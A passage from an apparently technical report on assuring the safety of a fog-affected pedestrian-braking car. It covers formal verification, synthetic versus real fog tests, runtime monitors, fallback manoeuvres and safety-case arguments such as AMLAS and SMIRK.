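where x is one particular image and the computer adds b to every pixel. A verification tool works out the lowest and highest value that each layer of the network can produce over the whole range. If the lowest possible final score is still above the detection threshold, the statement is true for every b, including all those that nobody tested.

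A toy detector with two pixels shows how this works and why it takes a lot of computation. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and it reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. With pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.3. Adding the same b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to both pixels changes the score to 0.3 + b, which is always at least 0.2, so the detector still reports the pedestrian. A simple verification tool lets each pixel vary independently. It combines the darkest x₁ (0.5) with the brightest x₂ (0.5), gets a score of exactly zero and cannot confirm the property. If the tool splits the range at b = 0, the lowest scores it finds in the two halves are 0.1 and 0.2, and the proof succeeds. Large networks can need an enormous number of such splits.

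Blur works similarly if engineers define it as a gradual mix of the sharp image and a blurred copy. Each of these ranges has a single unknown, so it is easier to split than a range in which every pixel can change independently.

In 2017 the verification tool Reluplex handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the changes tested on it were as small as a single pixel. Verifying a small network over a wide range of brightness can be harder than verifying a huge one against a tiny change, because more neurons can switch on or off. Object detectors take more work because the proof must also cover the position of each bounding box and the step that removes duplicate boxes.

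Koschmieder's law describes fog with one unknown, β, once the distances and atmospheric light are fixed. A tool could in principle prove that the network detects one pedestrian in one image at every visibility from 50 to 200 metres. However, real fog does not follow the formula exactly. It drifts in patches, glows around headlights and leaves moisture on the lens, so a real foggy image would almost certainly lie outside the set that the proof covers. The proof would also not extend to other images of pedestrians. Proofs suit degradations that engineers can describe exactly, such as a known error in the camera's gain or a dead pixel that could take any value.

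### From synthetic fog to real fog

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took a range of networks that label every pixel as road, person and so on, and compared their scores on synthetic corruption with their scores in real bad weather. Averaged over 15 corruption types, the correlation was 0.759, and they take this as support for using synthetic tests. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost correlated more strongly with performance in real fog (0.680) than synthetic fog did. This may be partly because the synthetic fog is a cloudy pattern laid over the image regardless of distance.

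Even a perfect correlation between error rates in synthetic and real fog would not justify using one rate in place of the other. If every network missed twice as many people in real fog as in synthetic fog, tests in synthetic fog would rank the networks correctly but report half the real miss rate for each.

Wang and colleagues give absolute scores. They trained detectors on clear recordings from Beijing and tested them on real fog and on clear scenes with simulated fog. These are their AP scores for detecting cars in three dimensions, without the tool that left the images unchanged:

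| Sensor | Real fog | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Radar (Arbe) | 9.0 | 28.6 |

The real and simulated fog are in different scenes, which complicates the comparison in which simulated fog looks far too easy for the camera and too hard for the lidar. The radar scores suggest that the difference in scenes matters a great deal. Fog hardly weakens radar signals, yet the radar scored 9.0 in real fog and 44.1 in moderate snow. The real foggy scenes were probably difficult for other reasons, such as distant or hidden cars, which may also explain some of the camera's loss.

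Mohamed and Huang tested whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog and found that it did not. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.065 mAP on their 1,140 real images, and detectors trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are so low that differences in region and camera may have hidden any effect of the fog. Training on roughly 800 of the real images raised the score on the remaining test images to about 0.26.

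The researchers also asked 22 people whether their synthetic fog or a rival version looked more realistic. The participants chose the researchers' fog in 93% of the comparisons, but a detector pre-trained on it did no better in real fog than one pre-trained on the rival version. An assessor should therefore give little weight to the claim that synthetic images look realistic.

Camera noise is an easily overlooked difference. In a real camera, most of the noise arises after the fog has weakened the light from the scene. An editing program applies the formula to a finished image, so it weakens the noise along with the scene. In real fog, the coat and the road differ by only 3 or 4 grey levels, and noise of 2 levels would remain at about 2. In the synthetic image, that noise would fall to about 0.2, making the pedestrian much easier to find. *SynFog* (2024) simulates the light and the camera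 in more detail. In a small fog chamber, its images followed the same trend as real ones as the fog thickened, while images made with the plain formula did not.

Lidar simulations of fog need to model droplet sizes as well as visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that modelling droplet sizes made a clear difference to detection accuracy in strong fog, but little in moderate fog.

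Recordings of the same scene with and without real fog would most directly narrow the gap between synthetic and real fog. *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019) has such recordings of four scenes in a chamber, by day and night, in clear air, in rain at two strengths, and in fog at 17 measured visibilities from 20 to 100 metres. Engineers could add their synthetic fog to the clear images and run the network on both these and the real fog images. If, at 50 metres' visibility, it misses the dummy in 10% of the real images and 4% of the synthetic ones, the synthetic curve understates the miss rate at that visibility, and the difference cannot come from the scene.

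A fog chamber has no traffic or open sky, so the engineers would still need road recordings from a car with a visibility meter. They should write down the miss rate they expect at each visibility before they look at the results. If the road results contradict the prediction, synthetic fog remains useful for comparing versions of the network, but the claim about the miss rate has to be based on encounters in real fog.

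## Detecting degradation in operation and responding to it

The miss rates from perturbation tests apply at a known visibility, but on the road a runtime monitor has to estimate the visibility. In the fog-braking car, the monitor must detect the fog, or the network's failure in it, early enough for the car or its driver to respond.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect. An operating-condition monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, often using other sensors such as GPS. An input monitor checks whether an image is "out-of-distribution", meaning that it does not resemble the training images. A model-error monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of a wrong answer. The template for monitored systems by Bloomfield and colleagues also includes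 a guard for the health of the system itself.

In practice, engineers use several quite different mechanisms:

| Monitor | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | Frame times and pixel values | Looks for late or repeated frames, dead rows and saturated areas | Fault code | Accepts a valid image of fog |
| Blockage check | Several seconds of images | Finds areas that stay blurred while the scene moves | Share of the lens blocked | Mistakes a thin, even film for fog |
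| Out-of-distribution detector | Image or internal values of the network | Measures the difference from training data | Anomaly score | Accepts familiar images that the network gets wrong |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Network output and measured conditions | Looks up the error rate on similar test data | Upper bound on the chance of error | Uses the wrong bound if it misjudges the conditions |
| Sensor cross-check | Object lists from two sensors | Matches objects by position and time | Disagreement alarm | Stays silent if both sensors miss an object |
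| Rule-based output check | Object list over time | Tests a fixed rule | Rule kept or broken | Ignores objects that were never on the list |

A blockage check works only while the car is moving. It can raise a false alarm on a dark or snow-covered road, where even an unblocked camera captures little detail. Manufacturers rarely publish how often their health and blockage checks succeed, so most measured rates come from research on the other types.

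### Fog alarms and error alarms

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on a small network that finds the runway in synthetic images of a landing. Their input monitor calculates the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail in each image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. Their model-error monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those it produced for correct detections. They added artificial fog at three strengths to 2,212 test images, and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that was not there.

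These percentages follow from their results:

| Fog | Images with an error | Errors the input monitor rejects | Correct images it rejects | Errors the model-error monitor rejects | Correct images it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

The input monitor reacts strongly to fog, but it does not distinguish the foggy images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. In light and medium fog, it rejects correct images slightly more often than errors, so rejecting the same number of images at random would work as well. The input monitor would still be useful if heavy fog lay outside the ODD, because the aircraft should then reject every heavy-fog image. The model-error monitor is about twice as likely to reject an error as a correct image, but it lets through more than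 70% of the errors.

On the test images without added fog, the three types of monitor together rejected about half of the errors and 39% of the correct images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of correct images too high for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types and judged each image separately, so other designs may perform better.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the problem would remain even with a perfect detector of unusual images. They simulated one by using the known origin of each test image. In most of their experiments with unfamiliar kinds of object, it accepted more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also fail on ordinary images. It accepted a larger share when the unusual images were ones with altered brightness, blur or deliberate manipulation. Such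 a detector also commonly rejects correct answers. In one example, a moderate change in brightness reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the changed images would discard four correct answers for every error.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, uses the same criterion. Under this criterion, evidence for a monitor applies only to the network it was tested with. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) set three detectors to reject 95% of images made of random noise. The simplest detector also rejected 3% of normal images with one network and 98% with another. A manufacturer that retrains its pedestrian detector therefore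 has to test the monitor again, even if the monitor's code is unchanged.

### Attaching an error bound to each output

An uncertainty wrapper attaches a situation-dependent error bound to each of a network's outputs without changing the network. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two parts. A quality model sorts the current input by measured conditions, such as rain or darkness, and looks up the error rate on test data from the same conditions. A scope model uses data such as GPS coordinates to estimate whether the vehicle is somewhere its designers intended it to operate. The wrapper combines the two into an upper bound on the chance that the output is wrong, at a stated confidence level.

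Suppose the quality model has a group for dusk with 50 to 75 metres of visibility. If the group contains 598 independent test encounters without an error, the wrapper can attach an upper bound of 0.5% on the error probability at 95% confidence. With 59 error-free encounters, the bound is about 5%. The bound also jumps at the edge of a group, so readings of 74 and 76 metres can lead to very different bounds. The 2022 study looks for ways to soften these jumps. If a monitor reads 100 metres when the true visibility is 50, the wrapper uses the bound from the wrong group.

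A bound attached to each detected object cannot cover a missed pedestrian, and neither can a confidence score. In the fog case, the engineers would have to apply the uncertainty wrapper to a statement about the road, such as "no pedestrian within 30 metres". Such a statement can draw on several images. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) combines successive images of a traffic sign and reports better accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

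Knowing the conditions also lets the car change how it uses the network's confidence scores. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a paper on work in progress, keep the network fixed and set a separate detection threshold for each kind of weather. They choose the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images, R is the average share of objects missed in them and α is the allowed share. If new images come from the same conditions, the expected share of missed objects is then at most α. With α at 0.005, the method needs at least 199 images even if the network misses nothing in them.

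Taylor and colleagues used a much looser α of 0.2. On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all weather. Separate thresholds kept misses just under 20% in every condition but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On night images from another dataset, the same miss rate came with 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

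They therefore propose letting the developer set the price. Let λ be the number of false detections the developer would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a detection is real. Keeping the detection has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it costs λp. The car should keep it when λp ≥ 1 − p, which means

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ at 99, the car would keep anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. Unlike the separate thresholds, this rule does not require the car to identify the weather. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not isolate fog.

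### Checking against another sensor or a fixed rule

A monitor can detect possible degradation by comparing one sensor's output with another's. If a radar reports something 30 metres ahead and the camera's object list is empty, the monitor can raise an alarm without identifying which sensor is right. The second sensor has to be accurate enough for disagreements to be worth acting on.

*Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses microphones to detect approaching vehicles that the camera cannot see. An existing acoustic method detected every hidden vehicle before it came into view, on average 2.29 seconds ahead, but raised 350 false alarms per hour. The paper's own method detected 88% of them, with an average lead of 1.69 seconds, and reduced the false alarms to 107 per hour. The 107 figure comes from only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard, and its 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 per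 hour. Even 19 per hour would be far too many to trigger hard braking, although the car could respond to such alarms by lifting off the accelerator. Microphones also would not detect a pedestrian standing in fog.

Rule-based monitors check the network's output against requirements that engineers write down in advance. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a framework called FAME, which turns such rules into small programs. Their rules use signal temporal logic, a notation for how signals may change over time. One example is

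G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds", so whenever an object within 30 metres is a pedestrian, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. The tested rule is similar, but requires a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car.

FAME monitored a pedestrian detector through 200 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. The other 100 scenarios contained rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of them, and FAME caught 29, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true detection rate could still be a little under 80%. In one run, the detector lost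 a pedestrian for 12 frames in low sun, and FAME detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

These results provide little evidence about pedestrians whom the network never detects. The rule applies only to objects already classified as pedestrians, so an undetected pedestrian cannot trigger a violation. In both failures that FAME missed, the network made a related error by labelling a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang also used the rule to decide which runs were failures, so the 93.5% is not the share of dangerous situations that FAME would catch. They report no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms are most likely.

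### Evidence for the monitor itself

Suppose the detector in the fog-braking car misses 5% of pedestrians in fog, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of foggy images. It is tempting to multiply the 5% by the remaining 10% and claim a residual miss rate of 0.5%, which would just meet the limit of one in 200. But suppose the monitor raises an alarm in only half of the images in which the detector misses someone. For 10,000 pedestrians, with one image each, the counts are:

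| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the pedestrian | 8,750 | 750 | 9,500 |
| Detector misses the pedestrian | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| All foggy images | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If every alarm leads to a safe response, the residual miss rate is 250 in 10,000, or 2.5%, which is five times the limit. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a monitor that measures contrast across the whole image might not react to a patch of fog around one pedestrian, where the detector fails.

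To meet the limit, the monitor must catch at least 90% of the detector's misses. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 29 misses, with the monitor raising an alarm for every one. At a miss rate of 5%, the team needs about 580 fog encounters to collect them. Testing the monitor on thousands of foggy images in which the detector works well would not provide this evidence.

The monitor and the detector can fail together from a common cause, such as a shared camera, a shared processor or a shared training set with wrong labels. A monitor that learns what is normal from the car's own recent images could also miss the slow ageing of a lens. Bloomfield and colleagues' template has a separate claim to justify the combination of guards, and that claim is a good place to address such causes.

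Alarm delay matters as much as the detection rate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a monitor that reads the internal values of a robot-control model. The paper calls for evaluations to measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time, with thresholds set on separate clean data. It tests how well its monitor ranks failures but does not test a fallback. A monitor that reads a model's written explanation also needs evidence about the text.

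A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) uses two scores, one for sensor degradation and one for a new environment, and raises an alarm when either reaches 100. Each score is a martingale, which means it does not grow on average while nothing has changed. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, its chance of ever reaching 100 while nothing has changed is at most 1%. On data from a flight simulator, the method identified the right kind of change every time and raised no false alarms. Telling the two apart is useful because cleaning the lens helps with dirt but not with an unfamiliar environment.

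If degradation made such a score grow by 20% with each image, it would reach 100 after 26 images, or 1.3 seconds at 20 images per second. At 50 km/h the car covers 18 metres in that time. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would lower the limit on accidental alarms to 0.01% but double the delay.

Because fog is rare, even a fog monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose fog is present for 1% of driving time, and the alarm is on for 90% of the time in fog and 2% of the time in clear air. The alarm is on correctly for 0.9% of driving time and falsely for 1.98%, so more than two-thirds of its alarm time is false. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes brief errors, but not the false alarm caused by a white lorry that fills the image for ten seconds. Drivers may learn to ignore the warning, and a car that brakes on every alarm may surprise the traffic behind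 it.

### Slowing down, restricting the function and handing over

The car should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles reliably. If d is that distance, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the highest safe speed v satisfies

d = vt + v²/(2a)

and therefore

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a reliable range of 30 metres allows a maximum speed of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. A range of 80 metres allows about 26 m/s, or 93 km/h. A wet road also lowers the limit. If braking is only 3 m/s², the 30-metre range allows 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

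The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, so a pedestrian who steps out at 15 metres is still in danger. The range also has to be one at which the network rarely fails, even in the worst part of the test results.

A car that meets a fog bank at 26 m/s is going too fast for the fog until it has slowed down. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it takes about 5.5 seconds and 110 metres to reach 15 m/s. With an alarm delay of 1.3 seconds, it travels another 34 metres before it begins to slow. The safety case has to count this period as exposure to risk, or show that the car can recognise the fog bank from a distance.

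Some systems cannot control the vehicle's speed. In the fog-braking car, the driver controls it, so the manufacturer can only restrict the function and tell the driver. A system that drives the car can also restrict itself, by no longer changing lanes or by not starting in fog.

Handing control to the driver takes time. At 26 m/s, the car travels 138 metres during an alarm delay of 1.3 seconds and the four seconds a driver needs to take over, and it has to drive safely with degraded sensors until then. A handover also works much better for some causes of degradation than for others. If mud covers the camera, the driver may have a perfect view through a clean windscreen, but in fog the driver may see no better than the camera does.

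### Simplex designs

A simplex design pairs a complex component that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. The complex component is normally in control. A monitor checks its actions and switches control to the simple component when those actions would be unsafe.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for detecting obstacles. Its safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is mathematically certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

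y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.3 metres for b, the algorithm would detect a 0.9-metre obstacle from 30 metres away and a 1.9-metre one from 80 metres. Under the braking figures above, those ranges allow 15 and 26 m/s. The lowest obstacle that the car must stop for therefore sets its speed limit.

In the earlier design, the safety layer treated nearby obstacles as dangerous even if they were in the next lane, and its only response was a full stop. Bansal and colleagues let it use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings, so that it can merely release the accelerator for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. They tested this in CARLA by making the driving network ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design:

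| | Network alone | Earlier simplex | New simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs in which the car finished its route | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Both simplex designs prevented every collision, but with either one the car did not finish the route when the obstacle was in its lane. In a separate test with another simulator, the safety layer reported the obstacle to the planner, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs.

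None of this shows that the design works in fog. The tests took place in clear daylight, and the proof assumes stationary obstacles and sensors that work properly. Fog shortens a lidar's range, so k and b would need new values for each level of visibility, and the safety case would need evidence that the car selects the right ones.

Letting the safety layer use the lane markings also creates a possible common cause of failure. The proof permits this use because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But the two can share a camera, and fog can degrade both. Bansal and colleagues give formulas for what happens if both fail. Suppose, using invented values, that a lane error causes an unsafe action with probability 0.2 (f₁), a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9 (f₂), and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5 (f₃).

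| Design | Probability of an unsafe action if both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Earlier simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| New simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues treat such double failures as outside their guarantee and accept the added risk to avoid some unnecessary stops. A safety case for fog would need measurements of how often double failures occur in fog. The proof also requires that the safety layer use nothing that feeds into the network's obstacle detection. A program that removes haze from the sensor data before both channels use it would violate this requirement.

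### When the fallback is the hazard

A driver could reasonably object that stopping in fog is one of the most dangerous things a car can do. Suppose the car stops in its lane and another car approaches from behind at 80 km/h. If its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the second car needs about 74 metres to stop. If the driver can see the stopped car only from 50 metres away, the second car hits it at about 62 km/h. Hazard lights help because they are visible from further away than the car's body.

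False alarms increase this risk. Suppose one stop in 2,000 leads to a rear-end collision and the monitor causes one stop per 1,000 hours. The fallback alone then causes 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, five times the total budget in the earlier example. A more sensitive monitor could make the car less safe overall, even if it catches more of the detector's misses.

The safety case therefore has to treat each response as a function with its own hazards and evidence:

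| Response | New hazard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Faster traffic behind | Reliable range at each visibility, and braking on wet roads |
| Restrict the function | The driver still relies on it | Trials in which drivers notice and understand the warning |
| Hand over | The driver reacts late or sees no better | Takeover times, and safe driving until then |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | The car misjudges the edge of the road | Trials with the same degraded sensors |
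| Stop in the lane | Collision from behind | How often it happens, including after false alarms |

The safety case should show that the chosen response carries less risk than driving on where the alarm occurs. On a quiet street at 20 km/h, stopping in the lane may well be the better choice. On a motorway, it usually makes more sense to slow down, switch on the hazard lights and continue to the next exit or lay-by, stopping in the lane only if the sensors no longer provide enough information for the car to keep moving. Yang and Wang likewise list slowing down, leaving a larger gap and alerting the driver as a milder alternative to an emergency stop.

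The manoeuvre may depend on the failed sensor. A car with a blinded camera cannot use it to find the hard shoulder, so it needs another sensor or a path it planned before the camera was blinded. If the manufacturer cannot show that any response is safe enough in a given kind of fog, the car has to avoid entering it. That requires a forecast, a report from other vehicles or a monitor that can detect the fog from outside.

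## Joining the evidence into one argument

The manufacturer of the fog-braking car now has a list of triggering conditions, a limit on late detections, test results and measurements of a fog monitor. Different teams produced them, often using different software versions and fog conditions. No single piece of this evidence shows that the car is safe in fog, so the safety case has to explain why all of it together does.

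### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation and a list of documents that fill it in. The method's developers, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) using a stop sign detector with illustrative figures.

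| Stage | Result | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Requirements | Targets for performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Too few images of heavy rain, so engineers add synthetic ones |
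| 4. Learning | A model and a log of design decisions | Choose the best balance between misses and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Results from independent tests | Find the level of fog at which the model breaks its requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the final hardware and a monitoring plan | Check that the smaller software library in the car has not reduced performance |

Stage 2 largely determines how much evidence the later stages must provide on degraded input. The levels listed in the example give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data requirement is to include images of every viable combination. The fog levels are "none", "low", "medium" and "high", so engineers would have to define them in metres of visibility before comparing them with an ODD.

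In stage 5, Paterson and colleagues deliberately include many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but engineers have to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate on the road.

AMLAS covers only the component. Its first template assumes that earlier work on the whole vehicle identified the right safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with a system-level standard such as ISO 21448.

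### Tying evidence to causes

AMLAS organises evidence by stage of development, whereas Burton organises it by its place in the chain of events leading to a failure. In the fog case, the training set has too few foggy images, so the network responds weakly to faint figures and misses a pedestrian, and nothing downstream corrects the error.

Burton derives four categories of evidence from this chain: the measured failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, the effectiveness of measures during operation, and measures taken at design time. For each weakness k, he requires

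E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k

E_k is the test result and VT_k its target. OT_k is the share of the resulting errors that monitors or other measures catch during operation, and DC_k is the share they need to catch. If every weakness meets both conditions, an assessor can infer, but not prove, that the overall failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants evidence that makes the leap as small as possible.

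If either the network or the fog monitor improves, the other can miss more pedestrians without the system exceeding the 0.5% limit. When the network missed 5% of pedestrians, the monitor had to catch 90% of those misses. If retraining reduces the network's miss rate to 1%, the monitor only has to catch half of them.

Burton also works through a pedestrian detector and links each type of error to a cause, a measure and a way to evaluate the measure. Three of his entries bear on degraded input:

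| Error | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set, judged by coverage of the ODD | Comparison with other sensors, judged by the share of errors caught |
| Missed pedestrian | Sensitivity to small changes in the image | Training on images altered to fool the network, judged by perturbation tests | Robustness certificates, judged by the size of change they cover |
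| False detection | Conditions that differ from the training data | None listed | Out-of-distribution detection, judged by the share of errors caught |

Out-of-distribution detection appears here as a remedy for false detections, not for missed pedestrians. A safety case that cites it as protection against misses in fog would need separate evidence that it provides that protection.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

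SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component. When radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an image, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes this check.

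The ODD is a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so they could build a complete safety case. They therefore exclude fog, rain, snow, darkness, low sun and dirt instead of showing that SMIRK can handle them.

The case covers some difficult views. The network alone found 84% of pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image, and 78% remained after the monitor's check. Distant children were also hard to detect because they cover few pixels. One data requirement is to include examples of the effects of known system failures, but the scripts that generated the images varied only the figures and their paths, speeds and distances. The case has no test results for camera noise, misalignment or an ageing lens.

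Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 images of figures it had never seen:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

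All rows except the last show percentages of all images, including the few without a pedestrian. The network alone produces too many false detections. Adding the monitor solves this but makes misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. The preprint also gives inconsistent values for the last limit, which is the share of sequences allowed to have too many misses. The limit is 1% in the list of requirements but 3% in the results table, and SMIRK with the monitor meets only the 3% limit.

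The test images contain a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and almost all the additional misses are of the construction worker. With the monitor on, misses rise from 74 to 87 for the woman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The training images showed three adults in ordinary clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes. All the additional misses are within 50 metres. If he appears at that range about as often as the child, SMIRK misses him in roughly 8% of images, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues check that limit separately for children, whose miss rate of 0.81% meets it, but not for the construction worker.

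A pedestrian in fog also looks unlike the training images, so the monitor could reject a correct detection. SMIRK would then leave the braking to the driver, and it never accepts an object it has already rejected. The reasoning is that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about needless braking. This reasoning is easier to defend in clear daylight than in fog, when the driver may not see the pedestrian either.

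An earlier version of the monitor checked the whole image and showed promise in spotting heavy fog and nightfall. It could not reliably reject the cones and other shapes that the team used as false pedestrians, because a small object changes little of the image. The team replaced it with a version that checks only the area around each detection, so it never examines a pedestrian the network has missed. A safety case that included fog would probably need both versions.

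Borg and colleagues also ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity every time, but still hit the pedestrian in two encounters that began with the pedestrian only 15 and 20 metres away. Even if the 25 encounters were a random sample, the system could still fail to brake in up to 11% of encounters, at 95% confidence.

### The fog argument in full

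In the invented perturbation test, the fog-braking car's network was late for 6.1% of pedestrians at 50 metres' visibility, far above the limit of 0.5%. At 100 metres it was late for 0.3%. The manufacturer therefore restricts the function to visibility of at least 100 metres, and the argument might look like this:

- Top claim: automatic braking for pedestrians is acceptably safe in fog
  - Context: speeds up to 50 km/h, visibility of at least 100 metres, a driver who remains responsible, and one named version of the network on the hardware in customers' cars
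  - Context: "acceptably safe" means at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour from failures to brake, and a separate limit on needless braking
  - Assumption: the wipers keep the windscreen clear
  - Claim 1: one late detection in 200 fog encounters is within the collision limit
    - Evidence: fleet records of how often drivers have to brake for pedestrians in fog
    - Assumption: customers meet such situations no more often than the fleet did
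  - Claim 2: the network is late in no more than one in 200 encounters
    - Evidence: 598 independent staged encounters without a late detection
    - Evidence: late detections at each visibility, with separate results for dark clothing
    - Evidence: a second check of the labels on foggy images
    - Assumption: the staged fog affects the camera as real fog does
  - Claim 3: the car recognises visibility below 100 metres and warns the driver in time
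    - Evidence: the monitor's readings compared with a visibility meter
    - Evidence: trials in which drivers notice and understand the warning
    - Assumption: no single cause makes the network and the monitor fail together
  - Claim 4: the car stays within the limit on needless braking
    - Evidence: false brakings per hour on foggy roads
  - Claim 5: the other claims remain true after release
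    - Evidence: a plan for field monitoring, and rules on which tests to repeat after an update

Claims 1 and 2 together give the collision rate, since 10⁻⁵ encounters per hour × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Claim 3 supports the restriction in the context, because drivers would otherwise rely on the function in fog where it does not work. Claim 4 prevents the manufacturer from meeting the collision limit with a network that brakes for every grey smear.

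The top claim holds only if all five supporting claims are true, so a strong result for claim 2 cannot make up for a weak claim 3. If an assessor gives each claim a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the 5% chances of error add up when they do not overlap.

### Three doubts and the evidence that would answer them

An assessor could attack the argument at its assumptions. Each doubt below is a defeater, a specific reason to question a claim.

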